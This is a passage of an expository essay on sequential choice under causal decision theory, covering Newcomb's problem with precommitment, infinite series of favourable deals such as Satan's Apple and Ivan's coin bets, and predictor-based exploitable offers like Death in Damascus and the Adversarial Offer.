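# Precommitment and Exploitable Deals in Sequential Choice under Causal Expected Utility

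## Choosing one step at a time under causal expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. Its standard rule is to rank acts by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one version of this rule, the agent judges an act by what it would cause and ignores what it merely reveals about the world. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one whose performance would be the best news.

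Philosophers have mostly compared causal decision theory (CDT) with evidential decision theory over single choices. Sequences of choices raise a further difficulty for CDT. Suppose an agent must choose several times and cannot fix today what it will do tomorrow. Each offer in a series can look good by CDT's standard even though accepting them all ruins the agent. In other cases, the agent foresees tomorrow's choice, dislikes what will result, and pays today to avoid it. Philosophers disagree over whether such cases count against CDT or only show how useful precommitment is.

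### Two ways of weighing an act

The two theories differ in one term of a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal formula in the version that David Lewis proposed in 1981:

Causal expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. P(K) is the agent's probability for that account, U(A and K) is the utility of doing A if the account is true, and the sum runs over all the accounts the agent entertains. For the evidential formula, put the probability of K given the act in place of the plain probability of K:

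Evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(K given A) × U(A and K)

This usually makes no difference to the choice, because an act that is good news usually causes the good outcome it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, one act is good news about an outcome it does not cause. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

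| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so "full" and "empty" can serve as the two Ks. The causal expected utility of taking one box is p × $1,000,000. The causal expected utility of taking both is p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is.

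To calculate evidential expected utility, suppose that whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it. Taking one box then has an evidential expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

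Suppose a follower of CDT knows that it will take both boxes, and therefore sets p at 0.01. Its causal expected utility for taking both is $11,000, which is also the figure EDT gives. The two theories disagree about the value of one-boxing, the act the agent doesn't take. CDT values it at $10,000, because the opaque box is almost certainly empty. EDT values it at $990,000, because an agent who takes only the opaque box almost certainly finds it full.

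The causal verdict also follows from dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and in the table the lower row beats the upper row in both columns. But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort because it is wasted if he is going to pass and wasted if he is going to fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states do not depend on the act, and the two theories disagree about what kind of dependence matters. A causal decision theorist sees no such dependence in Newcomb's problem, since the boxes are already packed. An evidential decision theorist counts the correlation between choice and contents as dependence, and so thinks the two-boxer is repeating the student's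 mistake.

### The same choice on Monday and on Wednesday

In this version, the problem takes place over three days. On Monday, someone offers the agent a binding, an arrangement that irrevocably fixes its later choice, in this case to take only one box. On Tuesday, the predictor examines the agent and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Wednesday, the agent chooses. For simplicity, the predictor is infallible.

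On Monday the contents of the opaque box still depend on what the agent does. If the agent accepts the binding, the predictor will find someone certain to take one box and will put in the million. If it declines, the predictor will find a follower of CDT who is going to take both, and will leave the box empty. These are ordinary causal facts about Monday's choice, so they belong in the Ks of Monday's calculation. Accepting leads to $1,000,000 and declining to $1,000. The agent would pay anything up to about $999,000 for the binding. (With the 99 per cent predictor the ceiling is $990,000 less $11,000, or $979,000.)

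On Wednesday, an agent without the binding takes both boxes. An agent who bought the binding would now pay up to $1,000 to get out of it, since the million is already in the opaque box and the transparent box holds a thousand more. The binding therefore has to be irrevocable. If the agent could buy its way out on Wednesday, the predictor would foresee that on Tuesday, and the binding would be worth nothing on Monday.

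By the second day, the agent's choice can affect less of the outcome. Its values have not changed, since on both days it wants money and cares equally about each dollar. It also has not learned anything surprising about the predictor.

Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their view, it may well be rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. The two judgments concern different acts at different times. A two-boxer who failed to prepare may have made a mistake earlier, but taking both boxes is still right given its present situation.

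Binding oneself in advance helps a causal agent, however, only if it happens early enough to influence the prediction. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a version of the problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. No binding the agent could adopt would influence that prediction, so a follower of CDT has no reason to adopt one, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

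### Trees, and three ways of walking through them

A table like the one above shows a single choice. For a series, decision theorists draw a tree. Each point of choice is a node, each option is a branch leading away from it, and the branches end in outcomes. Here is the tree for the calendar version, with the price of the binding set at $10,000 and the predictor still infallible:

```
Monday
 ├─ buy the binding for $10,000 ............ $990,000
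 └─ decline
      (Tuesday: the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty)
      Wednesday
       ├─ take one box ..................... $1,000,000
       └─ take both boxes .................. $1,000
```

The amounts at the ends are what the agent expects on Monday from following each path. On Wednesday, a causal agent at the second node sees a choice between whatever is in the opaque box and that amount plus $1,000, rather than between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

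The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes three approaches to sequential choice. A naive chooser assumes that every path through the tree is open and starts on the one that looks best now. On Monday, that path is to decline the binding and take one box on Wednesday, so the naive agent declines. On Wednesday it applies the causal formula again, takes both boxes, and ends with $1,000.

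A sophisticated chooser works backwards. It first predicts that it will take both boxes if it reaches the last node, so it rules out the $1,000,000 path as one it would not follow. Monday's choice is then between $990,000 and $1,000, and the agent buys the binding. This is the best it can do given what it correctly expects of itself, but it ends up with $10,000 less than if it could have relied on itself to take only one box.

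Resolute choice means carrying out an adopted plan even when a later step, judged alone, would favour leaving it. A resolute agent declines the binding, plans to take one box, and does so on Wednesday. The predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so the agent collects the full million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory questions what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences, all things considered, for the sake of a plan. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent is doing what it prefers. If it does not care, it is hard to see why it would take one box on Wednesday. The entry therefore takes sophisticated choice as the standard for rational agents, though several philosophers have based rules of rational choice on resoluteness and have replies to this objection.

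The best-known example of a tree with this shape is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to change what he wants. The economist R. H. Strotz formalized such conflicts between earlier and later selves in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), with a decision-maker whose ranking of consumption changes from one period to the next. The causal agent in the tree above has reason to precommit even though it expects no such change in its values.

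To keep the two kinds of case apart, Meacham sets conditions on the agents he uses to test a decision rule. They revise their beliefs on new evidence in the standard way, their utilities stay fixed, and they think it negligibly likely that they will depart from the rule. These conditions exclude many familiar reasons for wanting to precommit. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows she will forget this before she can bet, would like to fix her bet now. A drinker who could enjoy an evening at the bar if he trusted himself not to drink would like to commit to that in advance. These problems come from faults of memory and will, so they aren't evidence about the decision rule. Meacham argues that followers of CDT can still do badly when all the conditions hold.

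### Extra options and extra willpower

So far, "binding" has meant an arrangement that someone offers on Monday. But people also say they bind themselves when they make a decision and stick to it. Meacham distinguishes the two because a claim about binding can be true in one sense and false in the other.

In the first sense, an agent who can bind itself has additional acts to choose from. Meacham defines these acts using comprehensive strategies. A decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its utilities and the acts open to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns to each decision problem one of its acts, and so settles in advance what to do at every node the agent might reach. An agent can bind itself, in this sense, if each node of its decision tree has an extra act for every comprehensive strategy, leading straight to the outcome that following the strategy from that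 node would have produced. Meacham also allows for partial bindings, which remove some branches from the tree by fixing what the agent will do in some situations, and leave its other choices open.

(The $10,000 binding on Monday is a meaner thing than this. It covers one plan, on one day, for a fee, as real commitment devices tend to.)

In the second sense, the agent has the same options as anyone else but more willpower. It can form a plan and will then invariably carry it out. Taken at face value, this does not help an agent who strictly follows a decision rule. Meacham concedes, though, that one could model a person of iron will as someone choosing an act that leads directly to the end of the plan, which would turn the second sense into the first.

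Suppose an agent follows CDT at every node and also has unlimited willpower. If its plan agrees with what CDT requires at each node, the agent ends up exactly where a weak-willed follower of CDT would. If the plan conflicts with CDT at some node, the agent can carry it out only by departing from CDT, and so is not a follower of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the plan to take one box requires the agent to pass up an available $1,000 on Wednesday. Willpower might well get it to do so, but it would then no longer be maximising causal expected utility.

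When binding is instead an extra option on Monday, buying it is the act with the highest causal expected utility at that node. Once the agent has bought it, the agent has no free choice left on Wednesday that the rule applies to, so it gets its $990,000 without ever breaking the rule. The claim that followers of CDT would do better if they could bind themselves can therefore be true only of binding as an extra option.

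The argument depends on defining a "follower" strictly, as someone who maximises causal expected utility at every step. An advocate of resolute choice would accept the reasoning and conclude that the rule should assess plans instead. Meacham's distinction allows this, but it implies that the advocate is proposing a different rule. The advocate therefore cannot claim that willpower lets agents keep the old rule and avoid its drawbacks.

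### Losing for certain and losing on average

Ending up with $1,000 when one might have had a million is disappointing, but the agent in Newcomb's problem still leaves richer than it came. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that an agent that realises the opaque box will be empty would not pay more than $1,000 to play. They regard it as much more damaging if a follower of CDT voluntarily hands over money when it could have walked away and lost nothing.

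A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. A money pump is closely related and shows how this can happen one step at a time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, each time by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. He starts with C and $100. He trades for B, then A, then C, and ends up with the computer he began with and $97. No trade looked bad to him when he made it. Alex loses money because his preferences run in a circle, and in this simple version he also doesn't know what offers are coming. In the cases against CDT, the agent can have orderly preferences and know the whole schedule of offers in advance.

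An expected loss is weaker. It is a loss on average, as judged by an observer who knows which act the agent takes, so the agent may still profit in some rounds. The definition refers to an observer because a causal agent's own estimate, made before it takes its act into account as evidence, can be quite different. With the 99 per cent predictor, for example, an agent who gives the opaque box an even chance of being full values the two boxes at $501,000 by its own causal estimate, and pays $20,000 for the right to take both. An observer who knows that it is taking both values them at $11,000, and so expects it to lose $9,000. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent has a one per cent chance of making a profit of $981,000.

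An agent that briefly considered what it was about to do would refuse that deal, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer call it non-trivial to construct a case of voluntary loss from Newcomb's problem. They also think a Dutch book is a stronger argument where one exists. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to calculate expected value, so a defender of CDT may dispute the observer's calculation, but would find little to dispute in a set of trades that leaves the agent poorer whatever happens.

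## Endless series of favourable offers that end in ruin

Even an agent with orderly preferences can fall victim to a Dutch book if the offers never run out. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) works through several such puzzles, some adapted from earlier papers. These cases involve no predictor, and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

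The idea goes back at least to a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about an "EverBetter" wine that keeps improving forever. On any given day it would be better to wait until tomorrow, but someone who always waits never drinks the wine. In Gracely's "Devil's offer" (1988), someone in Hell may play once for a place in Heaven, and her chance of winning improves each day she waits. Arntzenius and colleagues also point to a similar but realistic problem, Cliff Landesman's 1995 question of when to terminate a charitable trust.

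### Donald's deals

In "Trumped", Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he makes a deal. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald would come out one good day ahead, and he accepts. The next evening, as Donald leaves Hell, God offers him two additional days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts for the same reason, and he does so each time God repeats the offer. If he stopped after k deals, he would have spent k days in Hell and would have 2k days in Heaven to come, a net gain of k good days. But he never stops, so he never reaches Heaven and spends eternity in Hell.

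In "Rouble trouble", Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars to take part in a series of offers. At 12:00, the bank offers him ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, if he burns number 1. At 12:30, it offers him the next ten if he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which is number 2. The next offer comes at 12:45, and the gaps keep halving, so the bank makes infinitely many offers before 1:00. Donald accepts them all. Each one makes him nine roubles richer, so after n offers he has burned numbers 1 to n and has 9n roubles left.

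At 1:00 he has no roubles left. He burned rouble 1 at 12:00, rouble 2 at 12:30, and each of the rest at some moment before 1:00.

The order of burning matters here. Suppose that Donald had burned the highest-numbered rouble in each new batch instead: 10, then 20, then 30. His pile would have grown by nine each time, exactly as before, but at 1:00 he would still have had numbers 1 to 9, 11 to 19 and so on without end. The size of the pile before 1:00 therefore doesn't determine what is left at 1:00. (The mathematician John Littlewood described a version of this puzzle in 1953, with balls going in and out of a vase.)

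Arntzenius and colleagues first propose that Donald goes wrong by ignoring the offers he is going to accept later. Considered alone, the bank's first offer is worth nine roubles. But if Donald is going to accept infinitely many of the later offers, he will burn every rouble he receives and end up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first, so the first offer is worth nothing to him. Had he taken this into account, he would have kept his million dollars.

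"Trumped" is harder to settle because the story leaves out whether God makes another offer if Donald refuses, and whether Donald knows what is coming. Suppose that he knows everything and that a refusal ends the offers for good. Then he should accept today's deal if he will refuse a later one, and otherwise refuse it.

But no prediction Donald makes about his later choices fits this rule. Suppose he predicts that he will refuse the tenth deal. That makes sense only if he would never stop once he had accepted it. But if he would never stop, he should refuse the eleventh deal, so he would stop after all, and he should have accepted the tenth. The same goes for every other deal. He also can't predict that he will accept them all, because then he should refuse the next one. He can't start from the last choice and work backwards, as a sophisticated chooser would in a finite tree, because this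 tree has no last choice.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues then give a case in which the agent does consider her later choices and still ends up badly off. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as she can.

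Meacham supposes that the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on. Having to leave the Garden is worth −10 to her. Satan offers the pieces at shorter and shorter intervals, so that he gets through all of them in two minutes.

If Eve refuses every piece, she gets 0. If she takes only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − 2^(−n), which is 0.5 for one piece, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. If she takes every piece, she gets the whole apple, worth 1, but loses 10, for a total of −9.

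Now consider any single piece, say piece n, worth 2^(−n). Let x be the total value of the other pieces that Eve takes.

| | Eve takes finitely many of the others | Eve takes infinitely many of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Take piece n | x + 2^(−n) | x + 2^(−n) − 10 |
| Refuse piece n | x | x − 10 |

Taking the piece is better by 2^(−n) in both columns, so it dominates refusing, just as taking both boxes did in Newcomb's problem. One piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve's choice about piece n can't affect whether she is expelled. Satan takes her through this argument for each piece in turn. She agrees each time, takes every piece and loses the Garden.

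The table covers everything Eve might do about the other pieces, and in every case she does better by taking this one, so she isn't repeating Donald's mistake. This holds even if she knows she will take them all. She is then in the right-hand column, where she will be expelled whether or not she takes this piece, and taking it gets her more apple.

### Deciding all at once and deciding one piece at a time

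Suppose first that Eve makes a single choice by handing Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's reasoning then fails. He is right that adding piece 1 would improve any list without it, but it doesn't follow that Eve must choose a list that includes piece 1, because many lists without it are far better than the list of all the pieces.

The inference works whenever there are finitely many options, which is why it is tempting. In their example, you are dressing for a party, and your green trousers go better than any other pair with every possible choice of shirt, shoes and socks. If you have finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, since otherwise you could improve it by putting them on. The proof relies on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best list, because she can always improve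 a finite list by adding one more piece.

With Meacham's numbers, it hardly matters exactly which list she chooses. No list is worth as much as 1, but the first twenty pieces already give her more than 0.999999. Meacham therefore lets the decision rule permit any act whose value is within some tiny margin of the upper limit. Cases with no upper limit are more awkward. Suppose God offers you any finite lifespan you name, and each extra year is worth as much as the last. Arntzenius and colleagues think that there is no answer to which lifespan you should name. One can only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two.

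In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one at a time and Eve decides about each as it comes. If she can bind herself at the start, she faces the same choice as she did with the list. She can commit to taking only the first million pieces, which leaves her no later decisions to make.

If she can't bind herself, the answer depends on what she thinks taking this piece would do to her later choices. Let q(take) be her probability that she would end up with infinitely many pieces if she took piece n, and q(refuse) the probability that she would do so if she refused it. Leaving aside any effect on how much of the other apple she eats, the difference in causal expected utility is:

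Value of taking − value of refusing = 2^(−n) − 10 × (q(take) − q(refuse))

Suppose Eve is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest. Then q(take) is 1, q(refuse) is 0, and the difference is 1/2 − 10, so she should refuse. Satan's argument therefore also needs the no-influence assumption, which is that Eve is sure her present choice does not affect her later ones. This makes the two probabilities equal, so the second term disappears and taking is better by 2^(−n). If Eve follows CDT and is sure of this at every piece, she has to take every piece.

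The assumption is strong, and it gets stronger as the pieces shrink. At the first piece, Eve has reason to refuse only if taking it would raise her chance of expulsion by more than five percentage points. By the tenth piece, that threshold has fallen to about one in ten thousand, and by the twentieth to about one in ten million. A person who suspected even slightly that one more piece would weaken her resolve would soon have reason to stop. The case therefore concerns only an agent who is sure that taking a piece won't weaken her resolve, and it doesn't show that followers of CDT would generally eat the whole apple.

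Making a plan doesn't help such an agent. Eve may resolve at the start to take a million pieces and then stop. But when the next piece comes, she is free to change her mind, and by her own standard she has reason to, since the piece is worth a little and refusing it would not protect her from ruin.

Arntzenius and colleagues contrast Eve with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and may say "0" forever and win nothing. They think that if Fred could form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and this would make him more likely to win, he would be irrational not to form it. Fred never gains anything by dropping his intention, whereas Eve would gain by dropping hers at every piece after the millionth.

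Even if an agent can influence its later choices, that influence has to be remarkably reliable to prevent ruin. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that a tiny element of chance is enough to defeat it. Suppose that after refusing the current piece, Eve has only a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. On average she will still take one piece in every ten million, so with probability 1 she takes infinitely many and has to leave the Garden. The same is true if she binds herself but the binding has a small independent chance of failing at each piece.

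Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors to make their conclusion about her easier to accept. Each advisor sits alone in a cubicle, wants only what is best for Eve, and decides whether to take one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, and we may suppose they have already decided. He does best for Eve by taking piece 37. Every other advisor is in the same position, so they all take their pieces and get her expelled.

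If advisor 37 thinks the other advisors are much like him, his refusing would be evidence that they refuse too, and a follower of EDT would count this in favour of refusing. Without such a correlation, EDT gives no protection. Meacham's version of the case applies to both theories, as long as Eve takes her choices to be independent in the sense relevant to the theory she follows.

### Ivan's coin

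Eve knows exactly what each combination of choices would bring her. "Trouble in St. Petersburg" gets a similar result from bets on a coin, and it comes from what Vann McGee called an "airtight Dutch book" in 1999. Bill meets a man called Ivan, who is going to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Ivan offers him an endless list of bets, beginning with these:

| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
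|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

A bet is void if neither of its conditions is met. Ivan sets each new loss at double the previous loss plus $2, and each new win at double the previous win plus $3. From the second bet on, Bill is half as likely to win as to lose, but he would win more than twice what he would lose.

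In general, bet n wins 3 × 2^n − 3 dollars with probability 2^(−n). For every bet after the first, the possible loss is 3 × 2^(n−1) − 2 dollars, with probability 2^(−(n−1)). The expected value is therefore:

(3 − 3 × 2^(−n)) − (3 − 4 × 2^(−n)) = 2^(−n)

The first bet is worth $1.50, because the coin will eventually land tails with probability 1. The first N bets together are worth 1.50 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 2^(−N) = 2 − 2^(−N) dollars, so each bet Bill adds brings the total closer to $2.

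If Bill takes all the bets, he loses $1 however the coin lands, so, as Ivan points out, there is no need to toss it. Suppose the first tails comes on toss 3. Bill wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4, and the other bets are void. The loss on each bet is a dollar more than the win on the bet before it, so he loses $1 overall wherever the first tails comes. If tails never comes, he loses $1 on the first bet.

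The $2 disappears because Bill's whole expected profit on a finite list of bets comes from the last bet, and an endless list has no last bet. If he takes just the first ten bets, he has a 511 in 512 chance of losing a dollar, which happens if the first tails comes on any of tosses 1 to 9. He has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, which happens if the first tails comes on toss 10, since there is no eleventh bet to cancel the win. With twenty bets, the prize is more than three million dollars and the chance of winning it is about one in a million.

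Some other selections have no expected value. If Bill takes only the odd-numbered bets and adds up the possible wins and losses in order, each weighted by its probability, the running total keeps swinging between roughly $1.67 and −$1.33 without settling.

One response is to blame Bill's utilities. He values every extra dollar equally, so there is no limit to how much an outcome can be worth to him. If there were, the later prizes could not grow enough to offset the later losses, and he would eventually refuse Ivan's bets. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, also criticize preferences like these, though not infinite utilities as such. People whose preferences give rise to the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with only finite prizes has an infinite expected value, violate what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The ordinary sure-thing principle is that if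 someone would prefer one option to another whichever of several conditions held, they should prefer it without knowing which holds. The countable version extends this to an infinite list of conditions.

This response may deal with Ivan's bets, but it can't be the general answer. In Meacham's version of Satan's Apple, no outcome has a utility above 1 or below −10, and Eve has no probabilities to weigh. Ivan doesn't need a customer with unbounded utilities either. Arntzenius and colleagues have him split each bet into as many small bets as there are dollars to lose on it, and offer each one to a different person. From bet 2 on, each person then risks $1 to win more than $2. Everyone has a favourable bet, and Ivan still makes money.

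### The jump at infinity

None of these series does any harm if it stops.

| Case | After the first N offers | After all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Trumped | N good days on balance | Hell forever |
| Rouble trouble | 9N roubles | no roubles |
| Satan's Apple | 1 − 2^(−N) | −9 |
| Trouble in St. Petersburg | an expected gain of 2 − 2^(−N) dollars | a certain loss of $1 |

If there were only N offers, accepting all of them would be the best plan in every row. No finite series could have the same structure as Satan's Apple, for the reason given in the argument about outfits. With finitely many plans, one is best, and if each offer is worth accepting whatever else the agent does, the best plan accepts them all.

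Comparing Eve's case with a finite one may seem unfair if she can't trigger the penalty in the finite one, so suppose that there are N pieces and Satan expels her for taking all N. Each piece is then no longer worth taking whatever else she does, because if she takes all the others, taking it gets her expelled. Her best plan is to take everything except the smallest piece. She can carry it out without binding herself, since at the last offer she will see that she would lose 10 by taking the piece and will refuse.

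Arntzenius and colleagues use Eve's case as a counterexample to a natural assumption they call the Deal Agglomeration Principle. According to this principle, if you judge each deal in a package favourable, whatever other deals you accept, then you are committed to judging the package favourable. Eve would be right to judge each piece of the apple favourable but the whole apple unfavourable. Since the principle fails for deals whose outcomes are certain, they see no reason to expect it to hold for infinite packages of bets like Ivan's.

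Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the underlying feature discontinuity at infinity. A sequence of choices converges on a limit choice that is worth much less than the value the sequence approaches. In Eve's case, the plans "take the first piece", "take the first two", "take the first three" and so on converge on "take every piece" in the sense that, whichever piece you pick, all the plans from some point on include it. The values of these plans approach 1, but taking every piece is worth −9.

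The standard definition of continuity for preferences is roughly that if every plan in a converging sequence is at least as good as some fixed option, the plan they converge on is also at least as good as that option. Eve's preferences violate this condition because every plan in her sequence is at least as good as taking one piece, but the plan they converge on, taking every piece, is much worse.

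Bartha and colleagues compare this with preferences that run in a circle, like Alex's over the three computers. Eve's preferences never form a closed loop. She prefers taking one piece to taking them all, two pieces to one, three to two and so on. But these improvements converge on taking them all, so after infinitely many steps she is back where she started, as Alex was after three.

An agent like this is open to a money pump. Suppose, using Meacham's numbers, that Eve is on course to take every piece, which is worth −9 to her. A trader offers to change her plan to taking only the first piece, worth 1/2, for a fee of 1, and she pays. He then offers to put back each of the other pieces for half its value to her: 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third, and so on. When he has finished, she is taking every piece again and has paid 1.25 in fees, leaving her at −10.25.

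If Eve foresaw the whole schedule and knew that she would buy back every piece, she would refuse the opening trade, because it gets her nothing in the end. But once she has accepted it, foresight doesn't help her. Each piece costs half of what it is worth to her, whatever she does about the others, so under the no-influence assumption she buys them all back.

### Making up one's mind by degrees

Bartha and colleagues test whether Eve could do better by changing her mind gradually as she deliberates. Their model follows the tradition of Brian Skyrms, who studied how an agent's probabilities for its own acts change during deliberation. For each piece, Eve has a probability that she would take it if she had taken all the pieces before it. She works out whether taking or refusing has the higher expected utility, moves the probability a little towards the better act, and calculates again. She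 reaches an equilibrium when further calculation would not change her probabilities.

In this model, unlike in the no-influence case, refusing a piece counts as a way of avoiding the outcome in which Eve takes them all, so refusing can sometimes be the better act.

Suppose that Eve starts with a 0.9 probability of taking each piece. The chance that she would go on to take all the remaining pieces is the infinite product 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × …, which is zero. Taking therefore looks better than refusing at every piece, and all the probabilities rise. Now suppose they reach 1 − 2^(−n) for each piece n. If she took the tenth piece, the chance that she would take every later one would be about 0.999. Taking the tenth piece or any later one now looks disastrous, so those probabilities begin to fall.

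Bartha and colleagues prove that the process can settle only when every probability is 0 or 1, and that every such assignment is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, Eve is certain to take a million pieces and then stop, while in another she is certain to take them all.

This doesn't help Eve much. The model's rule for adjusting probabilities can't change one that has reached 0 or 1, even when the calculation favours the other act, so she "settles" partly because she can no longer reconsider. The reasoning about Donald's tenth deal also shows that in each of these equilibria, her settled choice about at least one piece is the worse one, given her choices about the rest. Gradual deliberation doesn't single out a sensible stopping point or rule out ruin.

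Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor deliberation of this kind solves the problem. These arguments rest on the premise that an agent's preferences are faulty if a trader could exploit them, but Eve can be exploited although her preferences have no obvious fault. Arntzenius and colleagues claim only that Dutch book arguments have no force when the set of bets is infinite, and leave open what force they have when it is finite. On their view, an argument against Alex, who lost his money in three trades, could still succeed.

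## Offers from a predictor that cost the buyer money

Satan and Ivan need infinitely many offers to ruin their customers, but a seller who can predict her customer's choices, even roughly, needs only one or two. The customer pays her even though he knows all the rules from the start and could have kept his money.

### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a predictor who works against the agent, in a story they called Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death will go to the city named in his appointment book, which is based on very reliable predictions, made weeks ago, of where each person will be. If the man is in that city, he dies.

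Let q be the man's probability that the book says Aleppo. Under CDT, his probability of surviving is q if he stays in Damascus and 1 − q if he rides to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, he has good reason to think the book says Damascus, so q is low and Aleppo looks safer. Once he decides to ride, q rises and Damascus looks safer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) classes this as an unstable case for CDT.

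The philosopher Reed Richter imagined the man turning back repeatedly in the desert between the two cities. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 to him, that he loses 1 each time he changes direction, and that he is always 90 per cent sure Death is waiting in the city he is heading for. Riding on is then worth 100 and turning round is worth 899, so he turns. Now he is 90 per cent sure that Death is in the city he now faces, so turning round is worth 899 again, and he loses 1 with every turn without becoming any safer.

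The traveller keeps paying only if he fails to learn from his earlier turns. After a few of them, he should stop treating his present direction as a sign of where he will end up. Once he thinks the two cities are equally dangerous, riding on is worth 500 and turning is worth 499, so he stops paying. He also never had a safe option, so it isn't obvious what he should have done instead.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

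Oesterheld and Conitzer add a safe option, which a follower of CDT turns down. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so she filled both if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

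The table shows what the buyer gains or loses after paying for the box.

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 0.25 chance that it contains $3. The seller's average profit on a sale is therefore:

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

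A follower of EDT makes the same calculation from the buyer's side. Buying either box would lose him 25 cents on average, so he buys neither.

A follower of CDT instead uses the probability that a box contains money before he takes his own purchase into account as evidence. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, and box 2 contains money if she predicted box 1 or neither:

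P(money in box 1) = p2 + p0

P(money in box 2) = p1 + p0

Together these come to p1 + p2 + 2 × p0, which is 1 + p0. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below 1/2, so he must think at least one of the boxes has an even chance or better of containing the money. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least:

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Buying neither is worth nothing, so he buys a box.

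Suppose he puts p1 at 0.6, p2 at 0.3 and p0 at 0.1. Box 1 then has a 0.4 chance of containing money, so its expected value is $0.20 after subtracting the price. Box 2 has a 0.7 chance, so he buys it, expecting to gain $1.10, while the seller expects to make $0.25 from him.

They disagree only until he pays. Once he has bought box 2, he treats his purchase like any other evidence, so he too thinks the box is probably empty. He could have predicted this change of mind before buying the box.

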